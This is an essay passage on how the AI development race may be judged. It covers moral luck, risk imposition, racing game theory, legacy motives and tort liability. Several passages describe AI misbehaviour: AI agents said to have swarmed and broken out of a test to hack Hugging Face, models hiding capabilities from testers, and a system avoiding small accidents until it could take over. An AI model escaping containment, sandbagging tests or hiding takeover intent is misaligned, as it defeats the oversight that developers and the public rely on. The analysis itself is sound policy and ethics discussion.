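If powerful AI arrives and does no great harm, its developers might have found a reliable way to control it beforehand, or they might have gone ahead without one and built a system that happened to be harmless. People would have good reason to praise the developers in the first case and criticize them in the second, but the peaceful result would look the same in both.

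OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 is a small case of this kind. The technical report said that the model was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed to fully characterize the risks. Häggström finds the wording eerily similar to the report on igniting the atmosphere. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, and hardly anyone now remembers its release as a gamble. A model of that ability was very unlikely to be dangerous in this way, and OpenAI had tested for it. But the release would have looked the same from outside if the company's reasoning had been much worse.

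A long run of such successes can be more misleading than one. Häggström warns that small risks accumulate over repeated releases. If each release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49 percent (0.98^35). Yet anyone looking back before the disaster would see only safe releases.

Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from a record of survival. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people can never observe an extinction in their own past, however likely it was, so the record will tend to make such dangers look rarer than they are. They called this an "anthropic shadow". Teruji Thomas has argued that the shadow is largely an illusion, because survival is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one and so is still evidence of safety. On either view, the record would be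 weak evidence that the developers were skillful.

Later researchers may be better able to judge how dangerous the race was. After the Trinity test, physicists measured the nitrogen reaction and showed that the air could not have burned. If companies keep their old models, researchers could run them under secure conditions and see what they would have done with more opportunity or fewer safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Such experiments, if anyone cared enough to run them, could show that the developers of the 2020s had been right to proceed, or that they had narrowly escaped a disaster. In the second case, people might condemn the race even though no catastrophe had occurred.

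### People who owe their lives to the race

Many of the people who later judge the race would not exist without it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A change that affects where people work and whom they meet also affects which people are born. Parfit asked how many of us could truthfully claim we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. AI could change daily life as much as those inventions did.

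One of Parfit's examples closely resembles a technological gamble. A community chooses an energy policy that involves burying nuclear waste where there will be no earthquakes for a few centuries. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. Under a different policy, other people would have been born instead of the victims. If the victims' lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit still believed the community had acted wrongly. He thought it made no moral difference that the victims would otherwise never have existed, and that we can object to a policy because of the kind of lives it leads to, even if no particular person would have been better off without it.

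The problem probably has little effect on the forecast. Few people born in the past fifty years would exist if nobody had built motor cars, yet many people that age condemn Midgley. Most people don't ask what their own conception depended on before judging him. The problem also doesn't apply to anyone born before the race began, a group that in 2080 would still include most people over about 60. And if a catastrophe came within a few years, nearly all its victims would be people alive now.

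Love for particular people could influence the verdict more than the mere fact of existing. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace examined this in *The View from Here* (2013), partly through another of Parfit's cases, a girl who decides to have a child at fourteen. It would have been wiser to wait, and she could then have given a child a better start. But years later she loves the child she has, and cannot wish she had waited without wishing that he did not exist. Wallace argues that when we unreservedly affirm the people we love, we are committed to affirming what made their lives possible, including things that were wrong. He applies this to the comfortable lives of people in rich countries, which depend on inequalities they may think unjust.

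Critics reply that someone can be glad a child was born without affirming everything that led to her birth. A man whose parents met as refugees does not have to be glad that the war happened. But even if Wallace is right, his argument concerns regret more than blame. He holds that the girl's later love for her child does not show that her decision was justified at the time. Similarly, if a drug designed by an AI system in 2035 saved a man's daughter from leukemia, he might be unable to wish the race undone. He could still say that the leaders of the race had no right to gamble with her life.

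Later generations might condemn the race only mildly. Most Americans now agree that their country wronged Native Americans by taking their land, but few would give up the life they have built on it. If AI brings the long lives that Bostrom imagines, later generations may likewise express sincere disapproval of the race in their textbooks without wishing they had gone without its results. This would barely meet the definition of retrospective condemnation.

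The people with the strongest complaints would often be dead by the time later generations judged the race. Some would have died in a catastrophe. Others would have died before AI produced a cure, and their complaint would be about delay. Their relatives could speak for them, as the families of people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests did, but only if enough relatives survived and knew what had caused the deaths.

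### Judges taught by the winners

The winners of the race may also influence what people think of it, even without a conspiracy. GM and Ethyl controlled most of the research on leaded gasoline and many of the documents, so they did not have to forbid histories of it.

A government can suppress condemnation of its actions for decades. Until 1987, the Soviet authorities denied the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed millions of people in Ukraine and elsewhere. Condemnation came only because censorship weakened. A government or company that used advanced AI to entrench its power might not weaken for a very long time, and later generations would then be unlikely to condemn it even after a terrible disaster. It could also teach them to condemn the losers. If China won the race, its schools might teach that American companies had raced recklessly, and if the United States won, its schools might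 teach the same about Chinese companies. Either lesson might be partly true, but pupils' agreement would be poor evidence for it if they had heard nothing else.

AI systems could shape the verdict even in a free country, because people may ask them what to think. In August 2026, Garton Ash asked Claude whether OpenAI's agents had been wrong to form a swarm and break out to hack Hugging Face. Claude answered yes, but said it would resist blaming the agents. Garton Ash agreed and blamed the people who had trained them. The answer was sensible and he was free to reject it, but one competitor's product had helped a historian assess another competitor's conduct. Bratrud quotes Hinton's warning that things more intelligent than people will be able to manipulate them. A developer could affect the verdict without planning to manipulate anyone. If most people in 2080 learned their history from a few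 AI systems, small tendencies in how those systems discussed their makers could affect opinion throughout the world.

In the most extreme case, the later judges would be the machines. They would owe their existence to the race far more directly than any human would, so the reasons for attachment that Wallace describes would apply most strongly to them. They might condemn the people who built them for gambling with everyone else's lives if they had learned human morality from human writing, but otherwise they might have no concept of condemnation.

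## Recklessness, luck and the excuse that others would do it anyway

How the AI race should be judged is a separate question from how later generations will judge it. Critics most often charge the developers with recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is reckless even if nobody is hurt. Developers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more have conceded that they know of a substantial risk, so most of the argument is about whether anything justifies it.

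### Two careless drivers

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised the problem of moral luck in 1976, in two papers both called "Moral Luck". Nagel describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. A child runs into the road, the driver cannot stop in time, and the child dies. Suppose another driver has been just as negligent, but no child runs in front of him. Most people blame the first driver far more than the second. Yet most people also think it is unfair to blame anyone for what they can't control, and neither driver controlled whether a child ran into the road.

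One reply is that the drivers are equally to blame, but people notice only the one who killed, because nobody investigates the brakes of a truck that arrived safely. Michael Zimmerman, another philosopher, adds that the driver who killed the child is responsible for more things than the other driver, since he must answer for a death, but is not more to blame.

Defenders of moral luck think this is too simple. If the driver told the child's parents that he was no worse than thousands of others who got home, they would be right to be appalled, even though he was no more careless about his brakes than those drivers were. The law also punishes reckless drivers more heavily if they kill someone. In 1989, David Lewis discussed the similar practice of punishing successful murder attempts more heavily than failed ones. He compared it to a lottery in which both offenders run the same risk of a severe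 sentence and chance decides which of them gets it.

Nagel warns that once we start excluding luck from blame, it is hard to stop. Luck affects the situations people face as well as the results of their actions. He imagines a man who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina, but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Someone who discounts every kind of luck may end up unable to blame anybody.

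This disagreement matters less for the AI race than it seems, because both sides accept that the driver who got home did something wrong. If blame depends only on the decision, the developers already deserve whatever blame they will ever deserve for what they have done so far. If results count too, a catastrophe would add to the blame, but a good outcome would not cancel it. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that people will forget this if the race turns out well.

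Williams was more interested in gambles that people take on purpose. He imagined a painter, loosely modeled on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family and goes to the South Seas to find out whether he can become a great artist. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, and that even success might not justify him to the family he left. An executive who hopes AI will cure most diseases is in a similar position. If the cures come, he may reasonably feel he chose well, but the people he endangered can still say he had no right to risk their lives.

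### When a risk is a wrong in itself

Judith Jarvis Thomson took up this complaint in "Imposing Risks", a mid-1980s essay on exposing people to harm that may never come. Extreme cases are the easiest to judge. A man who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger on a sleeping stranger has wronged her even if the gun only clicks and she never finds out. But imposing a risk can't always be wrong. People who drive to work or light a gas stove slightly raise the chance that a neighbor will die, without asking the neighbor first.

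The difference lies partly in the size of the risk, but more in the reason for taking it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adds a test of fairness, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes, since most people benefit from the roads and drivers endanger one another. Frontier AI does worse. A farmer who never uses it would die in an extinction along with everyone else but might get almost none of the profits, and he exposes the developers to no comparable risk.

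Häggström illustrates the problem with a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes, with a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares this to the decision Sam Altman then faced about releasing GPT-5, and finds three differences. The odds in the AI case are unknown, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver asked his passengers first. He thinks each difference strengthens the case for restraint.

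The size of the stakes supports him less clearly than he suggests, because the benefits grow along with the danger. Someone with 40 years left to live who accepts a 1 percent risk of death gives up about five months of life on average. Gaining five minutes would not come close to justifying that loss, but by the same arithmetic an AI that added a year to everyone's life would be worth the risk. Like Bostrom's model, the calculation leaves out people not yet born. Häggström takes the claims of the unborn seriously but thinks that arguing about them is an impractical detour when people now alive are in danger. Whatever the benefits, nobody has been able to refuse the risk from AI.

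It is also not obvious how people could give informed consent to the risks of AI. Häggström borrows a dilemma from Hansson. If each of eight billion people had a veto, no large project would ever go ahead, but if they have no veto, whatever they have given is not informed consent. He proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

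### The Faust parameter and the bridge

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to worry about. He would not object to releasing a model with a one in 10^30 chance of ending civilization, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global disaster. At one in a million, the expected toll among eight billion people is 8,000 deaths, which he calls a great many for a single product. He still hesitates to forbid such a release on that ground alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

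In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the greatest chance of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent. Häggström treats the figure as a threshold for halting AI development, but Aaronson was considering accepting that risk for something much grander than a new chatbot. A reader replied under the post that nobody could reasonably put the danger from AI as low as 2 percent, so Aaronson should already be against it.

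Even someone who accepts 2 percent has to decide what it covers. Because risks accumulate, someone who accepts it separately for each of 35 releases has accepted a total risk of just over half. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases down to 2 percent, the risk p of each one would have to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^35 = 0.02

which makes p about 1 in 1,700.

The formula assumes that each release carries its own independent risk. The danger might instead depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether systems of this kind turn against people at all once they are able to. If there were a 2 percent chance that they do, and the first release revealed the answer, the next 34 would add no risk. The real total probably lies between these cases. But newer models can do things that older ones could not, so a safe release is weaker evidence that later ones will be safe than it would be if all the models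 were alike.

The bridge standard that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse over fifty years, is far stricter than 2 percent and about right for the most demanding class of structure. The European design code sets a target of roughly 1 in 120,000 over fifty years for structures whose collapse would be especially grave, and about 1 in 14,000 for ordinary ones. These are design targets rather than observed failure rates, since bridges also fall because ships hit them, floods undermine them or people make mistakes. Still, a 10 percent risk is more than a thousand times the target for an ordinary building.

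Bridge engineers can calculate whether a bridge will hold because they know how strong steel is and how much trucks weigh. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and Häggström gives reasons to doubt that testing will supply them soon. Testers cannot try every situation a model will meet. A clever enough model might notice the test and hide what it can do. And a company has to run a model on its own premises to test it, which may itself be dangerous.

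Developers can be blamed even though the estimates are so uncertain. An engineer who could not say whether a bridge had a 1 in 5 or a 1 in 5 million chance of collapse would not get permission to open it. Häggström therefore puts the burden of proof on the developers. As a general rule, this would be as impractical as Yandell Henderson's demand for absolute proof that leaded gasoline was safe. It is more reasonable to demand more proof when the worst outcome is larger and harder to reverse, and extinction is the extreme case of both.

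### "We could not have known"

Ignorance of the danger excuses the developers only if it was not their own fault. The heads of the leading companies cannot use this excuse. Altman wrote, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. They may not know which fault would cause the disaster, but they cannot plead ignorance when they knew of the general danger.

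Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of If Anyone Builds It that they suspect many executives do not quite believe what they say about the end of the world, because they show no sign of grief or horror when they talk about it. If so, these executives are less conscious of the risk than they sound, and so less reckless in the strict sense.

In 1877 the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner has doubts about the ship, but he talks himself out of them and watches her leave with a light heart. When she sinks, Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, however sincere his belief that she was safe, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence before him. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

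A developer who really thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has a better claim to the excuse, if he reached that view by looking fairly at the evidence. But after the attack on Hugging Face, no developer can say it never occurred to him that a model might break out of a test.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been slow to work on AI because he did not want to make *The Terminator* real. Then, he said, he realized it was happening whether he took part or not, and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This argument excuses him only if somebody else would have built equally dangerous systems at about the same time, his joining made matters no worse, and a person who makes no difference does no wrong.

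Philosophers have long disputed the idea that making no difference is enough to excuse an act. In 1973 Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams thought this didn't obviously settle the matter, because George himself would be doing the work. Derek Parfit described two assassins who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither assassin made a difference, but together they murdered him, so an excuse that clears both must be faulty. The excuse would also stop an AI company from taking credit for the cures its product leads to, since the product would have existed anyway.

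The industry's history counts against the claim that joining the race changes nothing. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new company cited its rivals as a reason to exist while adding to the competition that the others cited.

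The premise that others would go ahead can also stop being true. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He resigned when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. Few of his colleagues did, although most had joined for the same reason.

### Is racing a good strategy?

Governments have a stronger version of the excuse, because a country that stops alone may leave a hostile power in control. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this argument and reject it. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is near, that whoever controls it first could gain the power to dominate the world, that it matters greatly which country that is, and that rivals are racing too. They add that people would get the benefits sooner, that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models,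 and that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does AI research.

The two philosophers give each outcome of the choice a number for how good it is for a country, and they change these numbers as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | One races alone (racer / other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 2 each |
| After counting more of the risks | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 1 each |
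| If winning brings less power | 3 each | 3 / 0 | 1 each |
| If cooperation works | 5 each | 3 / 0 | 1 each |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Counting more of the risks makes the outcome worse when both race, but it doesn't change either country's best move.

Those risks go beyond AI that escapes control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list the misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war by a frightened rival, the breakdown of institutions under rapid change, and a gradual transfer of power to machines through competition. Solving alignment would directly address only one of these dangers. Racing also weakens safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Much of their work is also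 finding out when to stop development, which is of little use to a country that has decided not to stop.

The philosophers then question how much the winner would gain. A very advanced system might overpower a country with today's AI but not one that is only slightly behind. Spies could probably steal the leading model, since AI companies' security is far from good enough to keep out a determined state. A rival that feared defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centers. A very fast takeoff could give the leader its largest advantage, but it is also when the leader is most likely to lose control of its AI.

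They claim that racing stops being the dominant strategy at this point, with the third row. Strictly, it remains one in a weaker sense. A racer does as well as a country that holds back if the other side holds back too, and better if the other side races. So the case against racing depends on the last row, where international agreements make mutual restraint worth more than a solitary win. There the best move is to do what the other side does. If q is the probability that the rival races, holding back is better when

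5(1 − q) > 3(1 − q) + q

which means when q is below two thirds. The authors warn readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold means little. It does show that a country can reasonably hold back without being sure of its rival, if agreements are worth enough.

If a mutual race is worse for a country than letting its rival win alone, because extinction is worse than domination, then the country does better to hold back even if the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but do not rely on it, and they take no position on what a country should do against such a rival. It is also uncertain how much safer a country is when its rival races alone, since a reckless winner could still lose control of its AI.

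They doubt that such a rival exists. In 2025 they argued that no race between countries had really begun, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and companies published many of their models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still found little public sign that China was racing to superintelligence. They also noted that Washington had let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. They fear that talk of a race will provoke one. Their evidence concerns governments, however, and companies in the same country can race each other even if their governments are not racing. Anthropic's weakening of its pause pledge suggests that companies are doing so.

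The three risks in their title are that America might lose the race, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of AI. They are cautious about the risk of war, because political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another to stop research that looks harmless. But they think a crisis would be more dangerous if each side feared that AI was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, and that the dispute over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger.

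The best-known reply from supporters of racing is that a lead improves safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should compete hard because a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan works only if China neither attacks first nor resists, and if the American government cares about alignment, of which they see little sign. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

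These are good objections to the second half of the plan. The first half is sounder, because a leader with a year to spare can slow down more easily than one with a month. But it works only if the leader uses that time. A country that speeds up whenever a rival gains wastes its lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest an easier step: giving away solutions to the alignment problem, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union on locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This would also benefit the country that shares them, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

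### "Better a careful developer than a careless one"

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. It says that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic defends its part in the race as a bet that taking part and trying to shape the technology is better than leaving it to others. It accepts full responsibility for its actions and does not claim that it had no choice.

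The defense depends on the previous excuse, because it assumes that powerful AI is coming anyway. It also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals and will stay so, and that its care does more good than its competition does harm. Small changes can reverse that last balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race without the careful company carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, that the risk is only 10 percent if the careful company wins, and that it has a one in four chance of winning. If its presence changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall to 17.5 percent. But if the extra competition hurried its rivals enough to raise the risk from 20 to 24 percent when one of them wins, the overall risk would be 20.5 percent, higher than if the company had never existed.

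Nobody can measure these quantities, and the people best placed to estimate them usually work for the company. Employees make a similar case for themselves. When friends asked Aaronson how he could defend OpenAI's existence, he stressed that his own role there was to make its products safer, as he recalls in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who had estimated the risk from six separate claims, faced the question in 2025 when he left a grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that he thinks the technology his new employer is building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He does not think that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for superintelligence,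 or that the benefits of building it currently justify the danger. He wants governments and companies to make sure that nobody builds it until they understand far better how to do so safely.

This is not necessarily inconsistent. If the taxi is going to jump the bridge whoever drives, the passengers will want the best driver, and a skillful driver who takes the wheel for that reason may be doing them a service. He should also call the police, and stop the car if he can. Someone who relies on this excuse therefore takes on duties that a mere competitor does not have. He must press for the restraint that would make his own work unnecessary, and leave when staying no longer helps.

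Carlsmith accepts both duties in principle. He writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. Readers asked whether he would recognize that time, since he planned to accept shares in the company. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, because people with influence over a decision to drop out could lose a lot of money if the company did so. He said he would take the shares for now, partly so that he could donate money, and might give them up later. Another Anthropic employee wrote that shares hardly affected his judgment, and a reader answered that people are seldom aware of everything that influences them.

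The conditions for leaving are also vague. A commenter quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. He said that he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. In the likelier case, where a model might be able to take over and nobody could tell whether it would try, he would favor a pause if announcing it would shock governments into regulating, but might not if everyone would laugh and carry on. This makes tactical sense, but it also means that the more determined other companies are to race, the less reason a careful company has to stop, however dangerous its own model may be.

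## Whether predicted condemnation should guide conduct now

An executive could accept that people in 2080 will condemn the AI race and still ask why their opinion should matter to him today. Their condemnation might be evidence that the race is wrong. Even if it is not, people might behave better because they want a good reputation or fear punishment. Imagining what later judges would say could also help someone test a decision before making it.

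### New evidence or the same forecast

Suppose later generations will condemn the race if it ends in a survivable catastrophe and not otherwise. A 20 percent chance of condemnation is then just a 20 percent chance of such a catastrophe. Predicting condemnation makes a warning about AI more vivid but adds no support for it, because anyone who doubts the danger has the same reason to doubt the prediction.

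A prediction of condemnation adds something to an estimate of the danger when it rests on separate evidence about blame. A historian who knew nothing about neural networks could still notice that an industry was risking the lives of people who had never agreed to it, and could predict from the history of leaded gasoline that people would eventually think badly of it. Her forecast would be weak, because people seldom condemn an industry that did no harm, but it would not depend on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

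Later judges may also know more than people do now. Suppose an observer sees a 20 percent chance that researchers in 2060 will study the old models and find that the race was gravely dangerous. If they did, she would be 95 percent sure that the race had been wrong, and if they did not, 15 percent sure. Her confidence today should be the average, weighted by the chance of each finding:

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.31

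She can't adopt the 95 percent now just because one possible future would justify it, and a defender of the race can't adopt the 15 percent on that basis either.

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) discusses the general principle behind letting predicted condemnation guide conduct, which some philosophers accept. If a person reasonably expects to hold a belief with a certain confidence later, when she will be no worse placed to judge, she should hold it with that confidence now. Later generations may be worse placed to judge than we are. They will have more facts, but they may overrate how foreseeable the outcome was, or know only what the winners taught them.

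### Expecting to be glad

Harman writes mainly about desires, and she thinks the matching principle is false for them. One evening she wondered whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, realized that the next day she would be glad to have worked, and concluded that she should work. This seems sensible, but she then imagines the parents of a deaf baby who could give him a cochlear implant that would provide imperfect hearing. Without it he will probably become a happy deaf adult whose deafness has shaped his character and friendships. His parents will love him as he is and be glad they refused the operation.

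Harman thinks that the parents' gladness would be perfectly reasonable, but that they should still choose the implant. Many deaf people reject her view that deafness is worse than hearing, but her case against the principle needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not obliged to prefer refusing. Their later preference would come from loving the man their son had become, and that man does not exist yet when they have to decide. In the movie example, though, working really was the better choice, and her gladness the next day was a sign of that.

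Harman applies the same reasoning to the girl who considers having a child at fourteen. If the girl has the child she will be glad, but if she waits she will love a different child and be glad of that too. It doesn't follow that both choices are reasonable. Nor can the girl decide by asking which choice would make her gladder. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make all of them worse off. The mother would love a fifth child intensely, but would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent if she didn't have one.

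An executive may be right that people in 2080 will be glad of the race, because of their long lives and children who would not otherwise exist, and still have no justification for racing. Harman lists some ways this reasoning can fail. The later gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from attachment to someone, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Any of these could easily be true of gladness about AI.

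It is less clear that expected blame fails in the same way. Harman considers a principle that includes regret, on which someone should act if she knows that she will reasonably be glad if she does and reasonably regret it if she does not. None of her examples refutes this principle. A counterexample would need a person who did the right thing, with the best result, and yet reasonably wished she had not. Harman tries the case of someone whose choice leads to her own torture, finds it unconvincing, and leaves the question open.

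Blame also differs from regret because it includes a judgment that somebody acted wrongly, which makes it more like a belief than a desire. A reasonable, well-informed later judgment that the race was wrong would therefore be some reason to think so now, in a way that later gladness is not. But grief and knowledge of the result can distort blame, as love distorts gladness. A woman who lost her family in an AI disaster might blame developers who had been careful, and a man whose wife died waiting for a cure might blame the people who paused. If either course could bring blame, developers can't choose between them just by predicting it, and have to ask whether the blame would be justified.

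### The wish to be remembered well

A prediction of condemnation can still influence people even if it gives them no new reason to act. Most of the experiments on this concern the environment. *How Will I Be Remembered?* (Zaval, Markowitz and Weber, 2015) began with an online survey in which 245 Americans could promise a tree-planting charity part of a $10 prize they might win in a lottery. The quarter who cared least about their legacy promised $1.75 on average, and the quarter who cared most promised $3.41.

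People who care about their legacy may differ in other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment with 312 others. They asked a random half to write about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, which took about six and a half minutes. The writers promised $3.34 on average and the rest $2.31, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The writers also reported slightly stronger intentions to act on climate change. But the comparison group wrote nothing, so some of the effect might come from writing thoughtfully about anything. The evidence that a stronger wish for a legacy led the writers to promise more was also weak.

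Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action*, repeated the test with 988 Americans and had the comparison group explain how to make scrambled eggs. The legacy essay again raised donations, but the average gain across the three age groups was about 54 cents, roughly half the earlier figure. Older people gave more than young adults, but the essay did not affect them more. A third group, who wrote about a place they loved and how climate change might alter it, gave at least as much as the legacy group. Thinking about one's reputation after death therefore seems to raise donations no more than thinking about a threatened place does.

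The word "legacy" covers two motives, the wish to do future people good and the wish for them to think well of you. Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, tested them separately in a game with 230 people in China. Each person played with two computer players, received 10 tokens, and chose how many to put into a shared "forest" account. If the three together put in at least 15, the next generation could go on playing. People who had written about having a good effect on the future gave 6.48 tokens on average, against 5.67 in the comparison group. Those who had written about being well remembered gave 6.01, too small a difference from the comparison group to rule out chance.

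Arguments from predicted condemnation appeal to people's wish to be well remembered, so this result is discouraging for anyone who relies on them. However, the gap between the two prompts was modest, and Zha and colleagues point out that the players were anonymous. People will remember the heads of AI companies by name.

Other evidence is no stronger. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, report that persuasive messages about legacy helped in a group game where players could make sacrifices for future people. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, call the evidence for such appeals "suggestive but limited". In their analysis of surveys of about 110,000 people in 34 European countries, most respondents in every country except Latvia agreed with reforms to benefit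 future generations even if that meant sacrifices now. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the experiments tested choices about a few dollars or tokens, while executives would have to give up a lead worth billions.

The desire to be remembered well also doesn't always favor caution. An executive who wants future generations to remember him for curing cancer has a reason to hurry. Zaval and colleagues found in follow-up experiments that thoughts of legacy may change behavior only when people feel some control over what happens. An engineer who believes that others would build the same system anyway lacks that feeling, so this excuse may weaken that desire as well as the sense of guilt. Neals's hope that "our future selves" will not ask why nobody acted may motivate such people more, because he addressed a thousand colleagues, who together have more control than any one of them.

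### Blame that comes too late

Fear of blame can deter a company from causing an accident that people would survive. The columnist John Thornhill, in *Going faster will only slow AI down*, warns that any disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and excessive regulation, so even a selfish company has a reason to be careful. But Midgley and Kettering never had to face the condemnation of later generations, and human extinction would leave nobody to condemn the companies responsible.

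Lawsuits have the same limit. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, makes careless companies pay for harm after it happens. In a Noema article, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the damages would come to $10 trillion, which no developer or insurer could pay. Once a company expects bankruptcy, it has no financial reason to care whether the toll is one million or a hundred million.

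In 2024 Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to repair this by moving the liability forward. If a system caused a smaller harm that the company could pay for, and the harm came from the same kind of danger, a court could add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the company had risked. His aim, as he puts it in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In its simplest form the calculation is

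D = U / q

where D is the punitive award, U the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, and q the chance that the system first causes a smaller, related harm that reaches a court.

Suppose a model has a one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people. Their deaths would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss, U, is $80 million. If there is a 10 percent chance of a smaller incident, the award for that incident should be $800 million, which a large company could pay and would want to avoid. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the award would be $800 billion, enough to ruin almost any company. If it were 10 percent, the award would exceed all the wealth in the world.

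So punitive damages can put a price on small risks of extinction but not on the large ones that the developers themselves describe. Weil combines them with other measures. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he argues that courts should treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people are liable for harm even if they took reasonable precautions. According to Harvard College (2026), he was still making this case in early 2026 and planned to propose in a talk that developers also carry more insurance as their models gain potentially dangerous abilities. If no insurer would cover a model, this rule would in effect ban it.

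Weil concedes some of the objections. On the website of the Institute for Law & AI, he writes that a company that advances the frontier may lead its rivals to move faster and take less care, and that making it pay for the harm they then do would be neither appropriate nor feasible. Liability therefore misses much of what makes a race worse than reckless development by a single company. He also accepts that his method fails for dangers that smaller accidents don't warn of. A system clever enough to take over might avoid small accidents until it was ready.

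Another weakness is that a company could prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training its model not to embarrass the company. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this but argues that the size of the award should depend heavily on how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. That is the right principle, but a jury would have to estimate that reduction, along with the chance of extinction, on which experts differ by several orders of magnitude.

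The American constitution is a further obstacle to Weil's proposal, which would punish a company partly for harm that has not happened to anybody. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. In 2007, in a case brought by a smoker's widow, it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit.

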